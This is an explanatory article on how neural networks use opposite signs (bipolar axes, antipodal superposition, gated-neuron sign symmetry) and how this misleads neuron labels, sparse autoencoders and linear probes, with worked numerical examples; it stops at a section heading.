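# Opposite-sign encodings in neural networks and the errors they cause in neuron labels, sparse autoencoders and probes

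## Four ways a network can use opposite signs

A neural network has an opposite-sign encoding when positive and negative values of the same internal quantity carry different information. These encodings arise in training without anyone designing them, and they matter mostly to interpretability research, which tries to work out what the numbers inside a trained network represent. Many standard interpretability methods use only one sign. For example, a researcher who names a unit after the inputs that give it its highest values learns nothing about the inputs that give it its lowest. Other methods use both signs but rely on the assumption that the two ends have opposite meanings, or that their meanings stay the same in every context, and either assumption can be wrong.

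### Neurons, directions and the tools that read them

A neural network passes numbers through a sequence of layers, each made up of units called *neurons*. A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a learned weight, adds the products and a constant (the bias), and applies a fixed function to the sum. Its output on a given input is its *activation*. The plural, "activations", can also mean the vector of all these outputs at one layer. A common choice of function is the *ReLU* (rectified linear unit), ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A ReLU neuron therefore never outputs a negative value, but many current language models use gated neurons, which can output either sign.

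Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector for each token, the *residual stream*, which every layer reads from and adds to. No ReLU acts on this vector, so its entries can be positive or negative. The individual entries also have no special role. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) points out that one could rotate such a space, undo the rotation in the weights that follow, and get an identical model. Researchers therefore look for *directions*, which are vectors in activation space. Projecting an activation vector onto a direction of length 1 means multiplying the two entry by entry and adding the products, which gives a single signed number. For example, projecting (2, 1) onto (0.6, 0.8) gives 1.2 + 0.8 = 2.

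The working assumption behind much of this research is the linear representation hypothesis, in which every feature of the input (such as the language of a text) has its own direction, and the activation vector is the sum of these directions, each scaled by how strongly its feature is present. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, describe the hypothesis as modelling each concept as a ray. A ray starts at zero and extends in only one direction, but the projection of an activation vector onto a feature's direction can be negative, and the ray description doesn't specify what a negative value would mean.

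A *linear probe* is a classifier that scores an activation vector by its projection onto one learned direction. Researchers collect activations on labelled examples, such as true and false statements, and fit the direction that best separates the two classes. A common measure of success is the *AUROC*, the probability that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. An AUROC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than random guessing. At 0, the probe ranks every pair the wrong way round, which takes as much information as ranking them all correctly.

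A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) learns without labels to rebuild activation vectors from a few active entries of a large dictionary of directions. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, writes the approximation as x ≈ Wz + b, where x is the activation vector, b is a constant vector, the columns of W are the dictionary directions, each of length 1, and z gives the amount of each direction. Training minimises the squared error plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the entries of z. No entry of z may be negative, so each direction's contribution lies on a ray. Each dictionary entry, called a *latent*, has an encoder direction, which detects it in x, and a decoder direction, which is its column of W. Dorrell notes that the constraint against negative entries is common but not essential, and that it reflects the idea that components contribute in one direction.

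### Four cases

The simplest way to use both signs is a *bipolar axis*, a single direction on which each sign has a meaning. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Wieciech, Awrahman and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "pressure too high" and "pressure too low". Suppose a network stores the departure from normal pressure along the direction d = (0.6, 0.8). Pressure two units too high is stored as 2d = (1.2, 1.6), pressure two units too low as −2d = (−1.2, −1.6), and normal pressure as (0, 0). Projecting these onto d gives +2, −2 and 0. *AbsTopK* (2025) writes such an axis as αd, where the sign of α is the polarity, and uses positive and negative sentiment as its example. Because the axis represents one quantity, the two ends exclude each other, and values in between are also meaningful. For example, +1 is half as far above normal pressure as +2.

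A ReLU layer cannot hold a negative number, so the same quantity needs two units there. Any number q satisfies

q = ReLU(q) − ReLU(−q).

Two units that output ReLU(q) and ReLU(−q) form a *sign-split pair*. Their joint output is (3, 0) when q = 3 and (0, 3) when q = −3, and a later layer recovers q by weighting them +1 and −1. Neither unit is enough alone. The ReLU(q) unit, for example, outputs 0 whether q is 0, −3 or −300. On inspection, this unit looks like only a detector for high pressure, and its partner, which may be anywhere in the layer, looks like a second, unrelated detector. SAEs with non-negative latents can also split a bipolar axis into two latents. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) reports many pairs of frequently active latents with nearly opposite decoder directions.

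But the opposite ends of a direction can also represent unrelated features. Suppose a network stores the strength f of a feature for French text and the strength c of a feature for chess on one axis, as h = f − c, with both strengths between 0 and 1. A French cookery page with f = 0.8 gives h = 0.8, and an English chess column with c = 0.5 gives h = −0.5. The two features are *antipodal*, meaning that their directions point opposite ways and the cosine of the angle between them is −1, even though chess is not the opposite of French. A French chess column with f = 0.8 and c = 0.5 gives h = 0.3, the same value as a slightly French text that isn't about chess. That reading is wrong here, whereas a reading of 0.3 on the pressure axis would be correct.

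The positive side of a *reversing direction* represents a property in one context and its opposite in another. Suppose a probe for factual correctness gives correct answers a projection of +2 and incorrect answers −2 in an ordinary conversation, but gives correct answers −1 and incorrect answers +1 after another kind of conversation. Its AUROC falls from 1 to 0, although the direction separates the two classes perfectly in both contexts.

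In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) found reversals of this sort in Google's Gemma 3 language models. They gave the 27-billion-parameter version yes/no questions, attached each possible answer in turn, and fitted a logistic regression, a standard linear probe, to the residual stream at the answer token. With no conversation before the question, the fitted direction separated factual from non-factual answers to questions not used in training. They then added a short conversation before the question, in which the user declares that it is opposite day and asks for the opposite of every real answer. After a few turns, the non-factual answers lay further along the "factual" direction than the factual ones.

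Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the direction in that result may represent whichever answer counts as correct behaviour in the circumstances, rather than factuality. So they refitted it with opposite-day examples in the training data, which forced it to track factuality whether or not the expected behaviour flips. They then replayed two prewritten conversations, one about the model's consciousness and one in which the model explains the spiritual power of chakras and ends by describing itself as a god. Answers to general questions roughly kept their order along the direction, but answers to questions on the conversation's topic, such as "Do you experience qualia?", reversed. The chakra conversation is better evidence because the truth about a model's inner life is disputable. The reversal also depends on the researchers' choice of label. The same readings would show no reversal if the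 direction were labelled "consistent with the role now being played", and Lampinen and colleagues think role-play is a plausible cause. Directions for truth can flip in a similar way when statements change from affirmative to negated.

### Superposition, or why unrelated features share an axis

The French-and-chess arrangement misrepresents any text that involves both. The usual explanation for why a network would use it is *superposition*, the storage of more features than the space has dimensions. A space of m dimensions has room for only m mutually perpendicular directions, so any further feature must overlap with others. The presence of one feature then registers as a little of another, which Elhage and colleagues call interference. Superposition can still be useful if features are sparse, meaning absent from most inputs, because they then rarely occur together.

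Elhage and colleagues studied the trade in networks small enough to analyse completely, a set-up that *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) calls the standard theoretical model of superposition. The input x is a list of n feature values, each of them zero with probability S and otherwise drawn evenly from between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list to m numbers, with m smaller than n, and then rebuilds it:

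h = Wx,  x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

Column W_i of the matrix W is the direction for feature i. Training minimises the squared difference between x and x′, weighted by an importance I_i for each feature. The model applies a ReLU only at the output, so the entries of h can be negative, as in a residual stream.

The smallest nontrivial case has two features and one dimension. W = [1, 0] keeps only the first feature, W = [0, 1] keeps only the second, and W = [1, −1] stores both antipodally, with opposite signs. With W = [1, −1] and zero biases, h = x₁ − x₂, and the two outputs are ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁). If only the first feature is present, at 0.8, the outputs are 0.8 and ReLU(−0.8) = 0, which are both correct. Without the ReLU, the second output would be −0.8, an error as large as the signal. With the ReLU, errors occur only when both features are present. For example, values of 0.8 and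 0.5 are reconstructed as 0.3 and 0, each off by 0.5.

In general, when feature i alone is present at full strength, the loss on feature j is I_j(W_j·W_i)² in a linear network and I_j ReLU(W_j·W_i + b_j)² in the ReLU network. For an antipodal pair of equal importance, W_j·W_i is −1, so with I_j = 1 and no bias the loss is 1 in the linear network and 0 in the ReLU network. Negative interference therefore adds no loss in the ReLU network as long as only one feature is present at a time. Positive interference does add loss, unless a negative bias is large enough to cancel it.

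Let p = 1 − S be the chance that a feature is present. For two equally important features, antipodal storage with zero biases has a lower expected loss than dropping one feature whenever p is below 4/7, or about 57%. Antipodal storage makes errors only when both features are present, which happens with probability p². The total squared error then averages 1/3, so the expected loss is p²/3. Dropping one feature and always outputting its average gives an expected loss equal to that feature's variance, p/3 − p²/4. At p = 5%, this is about 19 times the antipodal loss.

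Trained networks behaved accordingly. Elhage and colleagues trained a network with two dimensions on five features of varying importance. On dense data, it stored the two most important features at right angles and dropped the rest. At 80% sparsity it stored the top four as two antipodal pairs, and at 90% it arranged all five as a pentagon. In the two-feature network, they varied sparsity and the second feature's importance, training ten networks at each setting. They found sharp boundaries between dropping the second feature, storing both features in the single dimension, and storing only the second. With 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the average number of dimensions per feature stayed at one half over a wide range of sparsities because the features had formed antipodal pairs. They measured the fraction of a dimension given to feature i as ‖W_i‖² / Σ_j(Ŵ_i·W_j)², where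 Ŵ_i is W_i scaled to length 1. For a member of an antipodal pair, this is 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2.

Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, rebuilt these experiments from scratch with three random seeds per setting. With two, four or eight times as many features as dimensions, no feature had a dimension to itself once sparsity reached 0.8. At the dense end, Bal's table classes all 40 features in a 20-dimensional space as having a dimension each, which is impossible. The printed formula omits the scaling of W_i to length 1 in the denominator, so a feature that the network hardly stores can score a full 1, as Bal's own example shows. Features can also seem to share dimensions when training is too short. With 20 features and 20 dimensions, where no sharing is needed, about 82% of features at a sparsity of 0.99 seemed to share after 1,500 training steps, but none did after 8,000.

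Which features end up opposite each other depends partly on how often they occur together. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks and found that features that never occur together pointed in opposite directions, while features that always occur together were perpendicular or, when the network had too few dimensions, side by side. Training therefore pushes features with opposite meanings, such as high and low pressure, into opposite directions, but it does the same to many unrelated features that never occur together, such as Korean verse and Python code on a single token. A cosine of −1 suggests that two features rarely occur together, but it isn't evidence about what they mean.

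The toy results do not show how common these uses of opposite signs are in large models, and Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear what carries over. Wieciech and colleagues provide some evidence from SAEs with signed latents, which they trained on two language models. Many latents were active on both the positive and negative sides, but a blinded audit rarely found an opposition that could be named. They warn that unrelated features sharing a latent through opposite signs can inflate a count of two-sided latents.

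### Computing with positive and negative halves

The features in those experiments were never negative. In a further experiment, Elhage and colleagues let the values range from −1 to 1, trained the network to output the absolute value of each, and also put a ReLU on the hidden layer: h = ReLU(W₁x), y′ = ReLU(W₂h + b). They chose the absolute value because ReLU neurons can compute it simply, as |q| = ReLU(q) + ReLU(−q), which is the earlier identity with a plus sign instead of a minus. With three features and six hidden neurons, the network learned this solution, up to a rescaling of weights, using one "positive side" neuron and one "negative side" neuron for each feature. On the input (0.7, 0, −0.4), the first feature's positive-side neuron outputs 0.7, the third feature's negative-side neuron outputs 0.4, and the other four output 0, so the network outputs (0.7, 0, 0.4).

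A network with 100 features and 40 neurons cannot give each of the 200 halves its own neuron. On dense data, each neuron served a single feature, but as the data grew sparser, neurons served more features. In one pattern from these networks, a single neuron holds halves of two different features. Its input weights are 2 for feature A and −1/2 for feature B, and its output weights are 1/2 and 2. If A is 1, the neuron outputs 2, which adds the correct 1 to A's output but an error of 4 to B's. If B is −1, the neuron outputs 1/2, which adds the correct 1 to B's output and an error of only 1/4 to A's. A second neuron corrects the error of 4 by lowering B's output even further when A is active, and the final ReLU turns the negative result into zero. So a neuron can belong to two pairs at once, and a search for neatly matched pairs may miss it.

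Like the output of a ReLU neuron, the firing rate of a nerve cell cannot be negative. Ichinose and Habib (2022), in *On and off signaling pathways in the retina and the visual system*, describe how bipolar cells in the retina (an anatomical name, unrelated to bipolar axes) separate light and dark contrasts into an ON and an OFF pathway, which are not exact mirror images. Gjorgjieva, Meister and Sompolinsky (2019), in *Functional diversity among sensory neurons from efficient coding principles*, explain that without an OFF cell, an ON cell could signal a decrease only by slowing down from a high baseline rate, which takes energy to maintain. In their model, every mixture of ON and OFF cells can carry the same information, but an even split does so with the fewest spikes, half as many as ON cells alone in a large population. However, Dorrell, Latham and Whittington (2026) show in *Convex Efficient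 Coding* that the optimal code has no OFF neuron once the variable is sparse enough.

### A sign needs a zero point

If the lone ON cell has a high baseline of 50 spikes a second, a rate of 30 is a positive number that represents a decrease. All four cases share this complication, because whether a value counts as negative depends on where zero is set, and in a network that is often a matter of convention.

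Many analyses begin by subtracting the mean, which can give a negative side to a feature that is only ever present or absent. If a feature is 1 on 10% of inputs and 0 on the rest, its mean is 0.1, so after subtraction its value is +0.9 where it is present and −0.1 where it is absent. If it were present on 90% of inputs, the values would be +0.1 and −0.9. The network has not changed, but every input that lacks the feature now has a negative value. A researcher who looks for a common theme among those inputs may well describe an opposite that does not exist. Researchers can check for this by looking at the distribution of values. Inputs that lack the feature should form one narrow cluster, whereas a true bipolar axis should have inputs spread out on both sides of a neutral group.

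An SAE treats its constant vector b as zero. Dorrell shows that for near-perfect reconstruction the best b is the geometric median of the data, which in one dimension is the ordinary median. Subtracting the mean (0.2) from the values 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1 makes four of them negative, while subtracting the median (0) makes none negative. An ideal SAE would therefore leave a rare feature one-sided where mean subtraction makes it two-sided.

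Probes have a worse version of this problem, because a direction alone has no zero point. The common *difference of means* method subtracts one class's mean activation vector from the other's, which cancels any constant the classes share, so the user has to choose a threshold separately. Measures that compare scores with one another don't depend on the zero point. Adding 5 to every score changes neither the AUROC nor the margin that Lampinen and colleagues report, which is the factual answer's score minus the non-factual answer's, summed over questions. A shifted zero therefore can't explain their reversals, but it could easily make a single score negative, which someone might then mistake for a sign of falsehood.

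A neuron's output is a clearer case because the network's arithmetic determines the zero point. In a transformer, a neuron adds its activation times a fixed output vector to the residual stream. It adds nothing when its activation is 0, and if it allows negative activations, those add a multiple of the vector in the opposite direction.

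## Labelling a neuron whose negative activations carry information

A neuron with negative activations writes to the residual stream when its activation is positive and when it is negative, so its label should describe both cases. The usual labelling procedure uses only the highest activations.

Neuron labels remain useful even though many researchers have turned to SAEs. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) searched Llama 3.1 8B for the neurons that make its verbs agree in number with their subjects. They ranked neurons by estimated influence on the verb, left the top ones alone and fixed the rest at their average activations. About 200 neurons were enough to keep the model's preference for the correct verb almost intact, and it took about as many SAE latents to do the same. Understanding what those 200 neurons contribute requires labels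 for them.

### How researchers write and score a label

To label a neuron, researchers usually run a large body of text through the model and keep the passages on which the neuron's activation is highest. A person or a language model then reads these passages and writes a label, such as "terms related to reinforcement learning". To test the label, another language model, called the simulator, uses it to predict the neuron's activation at each token of some new passages. The label's score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

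In 2023, Bills and colleagues used GPT-4 to write explanations of GPT-2's neurons and to simulate the neurons' activations from those explanations. According to EleutherAI, they prompted GPT-4 for each explanation with a list of tokens and the activation next to each one. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* applies a similar pipeline to SAE latents.

In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (2024), Choi, Huang and colleagues at the research lab Transluce labelled all 458,752 neurons in the multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They used passages of at most 95 tokens from chat logs and web pages. For each neuron, they gave a labelling model 10 to 20 top passages with the high-activation tokens marked. The model wrote 25 candidate labels, and the researchers kept the one with the best score. Scores can differ widely between candidates.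 For one neuron, "specific terms related to technical information or official documentation" scored 0.01, while a list of word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB" scored 0.86.

On 100 randomly chosen neurons, the automatic labels scored 0.61 on average. Labels written by one of the researchers, who could revise each label after seeing its score, averaged 0.55. Because Choi and colleagues had trained their simulator on automatic labels, they repeated the comparison with a model that had no such training. The averages fell to 0.38 and 0.34, respectively. The automatic labels still scored higher, but the drop shows that a score of 0.6 can only be interpreted relative to the simulator used.

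Every step of labelling can miss a neuron's negative activations. Ranking passages by highest activation excludes strongly negative ones, so the labelling model never receives them. Scoring doesn't correct the omission. Choi and colleagues scored each label on the 20 held-out passages with the most extreme activations of the relevant sign, plus 5 random passages included to penalise overly broad labels. A passage from the opposite extreme can appear in this test only by chance, as one of the random passages, so a label that ignores that extreme loses almost no score.

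Choi and colleagues dealt with this by running the whole procedure twice for each neuron, once on the passages where its activation was most positive and once on those where it was most negative. This gave 917,504 labels for the 458,752 neurons.

### Why the sign of a gated neuron is arbitrary

They had to do this because Llama's neurons are gated. A gated neuron has two input weight vectors, w₁ and w₂, and multiplies two numbers:

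activation = SiLU(w₁·z) × (w₂·z).

Here z is the vector that the MLP layer reads from the residual stream, and SiLU(x) = x/(1 + e^(−x)) is a smooth function similar to ReLU. It is close to x when x is large and positive and close to 0 when x is large and negative, with a shallow dip to about −0.28 in between. The first factor, SiLU(w₁·z), acts as a gate. When the gate is open (w₁·z is positive), the activation has the same sign as w₂·z. For example, if w₁·z = 2, then SiLU(2) = 1.76, and the activation is 5.3 when w₂·z = 3 and −5.3 when w₂·z = −3.

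Call the neuron's output vector w_out. Now replace w₂ by −w₂ and w_out by −w_out. The neuron's contribution to the residual stream becomes

SiLU(w₁·z) × (−w₂·z) × (−w_out) = SiLU(w₁·z) × (w₂·z) × w_out,

which is what it was before. Every activation of the neuron has changed sign, but the network gives the same output on every input. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, list this symmetry among the basic properties of gated neurons.

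Because of this symmetry, which side of a neuron counts as "highest activation" is arbitrary. Flipping the signs of any set of Llama's neurons leaves the model's behaviour unchanged, but a labeller who reads only the top passages would then describe the opposite end of each flipped neuron. Training doesn't favour either sign, since the initial random weights are normally symmetric around zero. A ReLU neuron doesn't have this symmetry, because ReLU(−x) is not −ReLU(x). The gate doesn't have it either, since SiLU(2) is 1.76 and SiLU(−2) is −0.24.

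A gated neuron's strongly positive and strongly negative activations need not have opposite meanings. Suppose w₁ = (1, 0) and w₂ = (0, 1). The input (3, 3) gives an activation of about 8.6, and the input (3, −3) gives about −8.6. These inputs are perpendicular, not opposite, and they have the same component along w₁ and differ only in sign along w₂.

Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, found the same geometry in trained models. When the gate input w₁·z is large and positive, SiLU(w₁·z) is close to w₁·z, so the activation is roughly (w₁·z)(w₂·z). If w₁ and w₂ have equal lengths, inputs along w₁ + w₂ give the strongest positive activations and inputs along w₁ − w₂ the strongest negative ones. The average directions they measured for 300 neurons of Gemma 3 4B roughly matched this. They also report that strong positive and strong negative activations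 are about equally common, and advise treating the two signs of a neuron as separate units of meaning. Labels based on the inputs for each sign may look unrelated, even though the two signs have exactly opposite effects on the residual stream, +w_out and −w_out.

### What researchers find at the negative end

Some neurons respond to related things at their positive and negative ends. Choi and colleagues highlight one whose most negative passages are about the Pacific Northwest, including Portland, Puget Sound and new homes in Kent, Washington. Its most positive passages include "east coast" and "Eastern Sierra". A label based only on the most positive passages would mention only the east. The positive end seems to follow the word "east" at least as much as the region, since the Eastern Sierra is in California. Choi and colleagues write that the two ends of a neuron are often related, but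 they don't count how often.

Gerstner and Schütze studied the weights of 12 language models. They measured the cosine similarity between each neuron's output vector, w_out, and its two input vectors, w₁ and w₂. Flipping a neuron's sign reverses both w₂ and w_out, so the cosine between those two stays the same. The cosine between w₁ and w_out changes sign, so they used only its absolute value. The six classes of neurons they defined this way don't depend on the arbitrary sign.

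In a conditional enrichment neuron, w_out is similar to w₂, and w₁ is roughly perpendicular to both. For example, a neuron might have a gate for "verb expected next" and a w₂ for the word "review". When a verb is likely, the neuron strengthens "review" if the residual stream already points towards it and weakens it further if the residual stream points away from it. The neuron therefore amplifies whichever sign is present. In Llama-3.2-3B, about a quarter of all neurons write to a direction they also read from, and more than 80% of those are conditional enrichment neurons, so they make up at least a fifth of the model's neurons. The weights do not show how often each sign occurs in real text.

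Gerstner and Schütze ran 20 million tokens of training text through OLMo-7B and studied six neurons in detail. One promotes the word "when" only if its activation is negative. Many of its most negative activations occur on "at" where the next word should be "once". Gerstner and Schütze suspect that the training data contains machine-made paraphrases in which "at once" has become "at when". The neuron's positive activations suppress "when" in contexts unrelated to time, so a labeller who read only those examples would have little evidence on which to base a label.

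Another neuron in the set mainly suppresses the word "again". Its strongest positive activations are often on punctuation before words such as "meanwhile" or "instead", where it seems to suppress "again" as a close but wrong prediction. Its strongest negative activations have no obvious theme. But some weaker negative activations occur where "again" is a plausible next word, such as after "once", and there the neuron promotes "again". These weaker activations come from the shallow dip in SiLU, where the gate is slightly negative. Labels based only on the strongest positive and negative activations would miss this behaviour.

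The case studies also give some support to the usual shortcut, because in many of the neurons one sign reaches much larger values than the other, and the stronger sign is often easier to interpret. But all six neurons come from the last layers, and Gerstner and Schütze chose them for ease of interpretation, so the pattern may not hold elsewhere. Even where it does, a labeller has to check both signs to find out which is stronger.

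### A high score for half a label

Ten numbers are enough to show how the usual score can conceal a missing side. Suppose a neuron's activations on ten inputs are

8, 7, 6, 0, 0, 0, 0, −6, −7, −8.

A one-sided label describes what the top three inputs have in common, so a simulator predicts 1 for those three and 0 for the other seven. A signed label also describes what the bottom three have in common, so the simulator predicts −1 for them. The correlations are as follows.

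| Label | Scored on all ten values | Scored after setting negatives to zero |
|---|---|---|
| One-sided | 0.84 | 0.99 |
| Signed | 0.99 | 0.84 |

After the negative activations are set to zero, the one-sided label scores almost perfectly. It beats the signed label, whose correct predictions of −1 now count as errors, so a pipeline that writes many candidate labels and keeps the highest-scoring one would discard the better label. Leaving the three inputs with the lowest activations out of the test has a milder effect, because both labels make the same predictions on the remaining seven inputs and score 0.99.

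Even a correlation of 0.84 overstates how well the one-sided label describes the neuron. Correlation ignores shifts and changes of scale, so it compares the activations with the best straight-line conversion of the predictions, which here turns 1 into 7 and 0 into −3. The label thus assigns −3 both to the inputs at 0 and to the input at −8, yet it scores higher than most real labels. If the test contained many more inputs with an activation of 0, the correlation would fall towards 0.70. The square of 0.70 is about a half, so the label would account for about half of the variance, as one would expect when it describes only one of the neuron's two signs.

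### Neurons that respond to a missing concept

Low activations can also show which concepts must be absent for a neuron to activate strongly. In *What is Missing?*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026) study this in image classifiers. They define a neuron as encoding the absence of a concept in an image if adding the concept lowers the neuron's activation. This requires only a negative weight from a unit that detects the concept, plus a source of positive activation, such as a bias or a second concept.

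In one experiment, a tiny network was trained to separate images with a green pixel from images without one. Both kinds of image also contained 8 to 12 pixels of other colours. The output unit for "no green pixel" learned positive weights for red and blue pixels and a negative weight for green ones, so it activates most on patches of the other colours. A label based on those patches would leave out green, the only colour that matters for the task, even though green is obvious in the patches with the lowest activations.

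For a realistic test, they used three networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. For every unit in the last layer before the classifier, they collected the 100 images with the highest activations. They pasted a small square into a random corner of each image, using either a random square or one of the eight squares with the lowest activation for that unit. They measured activations before any ReLU, because a ReLU would have hidden suppression below zero. In VGG-19, the mean activation was 2.98 without a square, 2.68 with a random one and 0.94 with a low-activation one. In ResNet-50, the means were 0.18, 0.16 and 0.03. The effect was smaller in ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, where the means were −0.14, −0.18 and −0.24.

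The low-activation squares had a statistically significant effect on all 512 units of VGG-19, 2,036 of 2,048 in ResNet-50 and 615 of 768 in ViT-B/16. The phenomenon looks almost universal by these counts, partly because its definition is easy to meet. Nearly any unit with some negative input weights will have inputs that lower its activation, and Hesse and colleagues chose the squares because they lower it.

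Hesse and colleagues tested whether this suppression affects the network's classifications. For each correctly classified image, they found the most important unit in ResNet-50 and pasted its eight low-activation squares around the image's border. This changed the classification of 84% of images, compared with 8% for random squares. However, a square that shows a different animal also adds evidence for that animal. When they allowed the squares only to lower activations, the figures fell to 8.2% and 3.5%. The unit's squares therefore changed about 5 more classifications per 100 images than random squares did through suppression alone. They consider this a conservative estimate because they used only one unit's squares per image.

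In the examples from Hesse and colleagues, the suppressing squares often come from a similar class. Pictures of Leonbergers, for instance, suppress a unit that matters for recognising Border collies. A label such as "Border collie faces" would be true of that unit but incomplete. They picked three of the eight squares by hand for these illustrations, and the full sets they show for two units mix several concepts.

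Ignoring absences can also leave a known bias in place. Hesse and colleagues trained a classifier on photographs of skin lesions in which every benign lesion appeared beside a colourful patch and no malignant one did. A standard remedy penalises the network for using the patch as evidence that a lesion is benign, but the network still treated a missing patch as evidence of malignancy. It recognised only 17% of malignant lesions when a patch was present. Penalising the use of both the patch's presence and its absence raised this to 43%.

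These networks all classify images, and low activations need more careful interpretation in a gated language model. Low activation of a ReLU neuron means suppression, but the lowest activations of a gated neuron may mark the presence of a concept, as they do for the Pacific Northwest. Hesse and colleagues give a similar warning about any activation function that treats both signs alike.

### Different concepts at different activation levels

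In the examples so far, the information has mostly been at one of the two extremes. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, argue that the values in between can also carry separate concepts. They use "neuron" for a single entry of a transformer layer's output vector, not for a unit inside an MLP layer. They recorded these entries for texts with known categories, such as the World, Sports, Business and Sci/Tech sections of a news collection. Within one category, an entry's values form roughly a bell curve, and the curves for different categories have different centres.

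Entry 1525 in Llama-3.2-3B is mainly associated with Sci/Tech. Texts near the centre of its Sci/Tech curve are about microprocessors and servers. Technology stories towards the upper end mention subscription plans and stock exchanges, while those towards the lower end mention marathons and soldiers. A labeller who read only the top passages might conclude that the entry is about business.

To test whether such ranges matter to the model, Haider and colleagues tried to erase one category at a time. They defined a category's range as its mean plus or minus 2.5 standard deviations, which covers almost 99% of a bell curve. They compared full erasure, which always sets an entry to zero, with range erasure, which does so only when the entry's value falls in that range. They applied each method to half of the entries in the second-to-last layer of GPT-2, which they had trained further on the news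 task. Accuracy on the target category fell by 87 percentage points under full erasure and 85 under range erasure. Accuracy on the other categories fell by 16 points under full erasure but only 6 under range erasure.

The result was weaker in Llama-3.2-3B, where 30% of the entries were erased without any extra training. Accuracy on the target category fell by 93 points or slightly more with both methods. Accuracy on the other categories fell by 66 points under full erasure and 48 under range erasure. The 48-point loss suggests that the categories' ranges overlap heavily, because otherwise erasing one category's range would hardly affect the others. Range erasure also changes fewer values than full erasure, so it would probably do less damage even if the ranges were unrelated to the categories. A comparison with randomly placed ranges of the same size would help show whether the smaller loss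 comes from where the ranges lie or from changing fewer values.

The evidence for MLP neurons is indirect, because the entries of the residual stream have no special role in the network. However, OLMo's "again" neuron, which is in an MLP layer, also has weak negative activations that carry information.

Several labels per neuron will still miss its negative activations if they all come from the passages with the highest activations. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) uses a group of language-model agents to sort a neuron's passages into separate themes and refine a label for each. It finds about five themes per neuron in Llama-3.1-8B and a little over two in Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B. But it defines a neuron's behaviour by the passages with large positive activations, so it finds no themes among its negative activations.

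### Choosing what to sample and how to score

Labelling both tails roughly doubles the work, but it is now cheap. The full run by Choi and colleagues cost about $21,000, or 4.6 cents per neuron for both signs. EleutherAI estimates that its pipeline could label 1.5 million SAE features of GPT-2 for $1,300, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods. There is little reason to label only one tail of a gated neuron, because the choice of tail would be left to chance. In a ReLU network, the equivalent step is to look at the lowest values before the ReLU, although a separate neuron may encode the other half of a signed quantity.

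The middle of the activation range is harder to label. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that the behaviours they want to explain sometimes depend on activations below those in the top passages, and that their labels may not describe these activations. Most activations are close to zero, so a random sample would consist mainly of passages that barely activate the neuron. Drawing equal numbers of passages from different activation levels avoids this.

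Labels for the middle of a neuron's activation range may also be worse. Shabalin and Piotrowski separated neurons by sign, showed a language model ten passages for each of two neurons, and asked it which neuron a further passage belonged to. With passages from the top of the range, neurons scored about as well as the features of a transcoder, a sparse model trained to imitate a whole MLP layer. The neurons' scores dropped noticeably more than the transcoder features' scores when the passages came from across the range. "No clear theme" may therefore be the correct label for some activation levels, and it is more useful than a vague phrase that fits everything.

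A score for the full range needs test passages from both tails and the levels between them, with the signs of the activations intact. The simulator must also be able to predict negative numbers, which a scale from 0 to 10, like the one Choi and colleagues use, does not allow. Researchers who already have one label per tail can subtract the negative label's predicted activation from the positive label's and score the difference. The correlation will usually be lower than a score from the top passages, because the test is harder. Reporting the error at each level of activation is also useful. In the ten-value example, this would show that the one-sided label is accurate for the top three inputs but does not distinguish 0 from −8.

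## Finding neurons that split one quantity between them

Labelling both tails of a neuron doesn't help when the neuron belongs to a sign-split pair, because its partner holds the other half of the quantity. Such pairs also work with GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU used in GPT-2 and many other older language models. It is defined as GELU(x) = xΦ(x), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. If the two neurons output GELU(q) and GELU(−q), subtracting the second output from the first recovers q exactly, because GELU(q) − GELU(−q) = qΦ(q) + qΦ(−q) = q.

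### Why a search for negative correlations fails

The obvious way to find such a pair is to look for two neurons whose activations correlate at close to −1. Suppose that q follows a standard normal distribution, and let P = ReLU(q) and N = ReLU(−q). Each half has a mean of 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.40 and a mean square of 1/2, so its variance is 1/2 − 1/(2π) ≈ 0.341. One of the halves is always zero, so their product is always zero and their covariance is −1/(2π) ≈ −0.159. Their correlation is therefore

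−0.159 / 0.341 ≈ −0.47.

The correlation is this weak because P stays at 0 for every negative q while N varies. With GELU, the correlation is −0.45. Sparse quantities are much harder to find. If q is zero on 90% of tokens and standard normal on the rest, P and N correlate at only −0.03, which looks like no relationship.

However, one half alone can appear to encode the whole quantity. P correlates with q at 0.5/√0.341 ≈ 0.86, although P has the same value for every negative q. The best straight-line estimate of q from P is therefore −0.59 whether q is −0.1 or −3. A high correlation between a neuron and a quantity is thus no evidence that the neuron lacks a partner.

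Large correlation searches have mostly looked for positive matches. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley et al., 2024) compared copies of GPT-2 trained from different random starting weights, searching each other copy for the neuron with the highest correlation to a given neuron over 100 million tokens. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (Nandan, Chou et al., 2025) used the same kind of matching at three stages of training. Both searches find neurons that recur across models, but neither would find a neuron's opposite half.

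### A test in four steps

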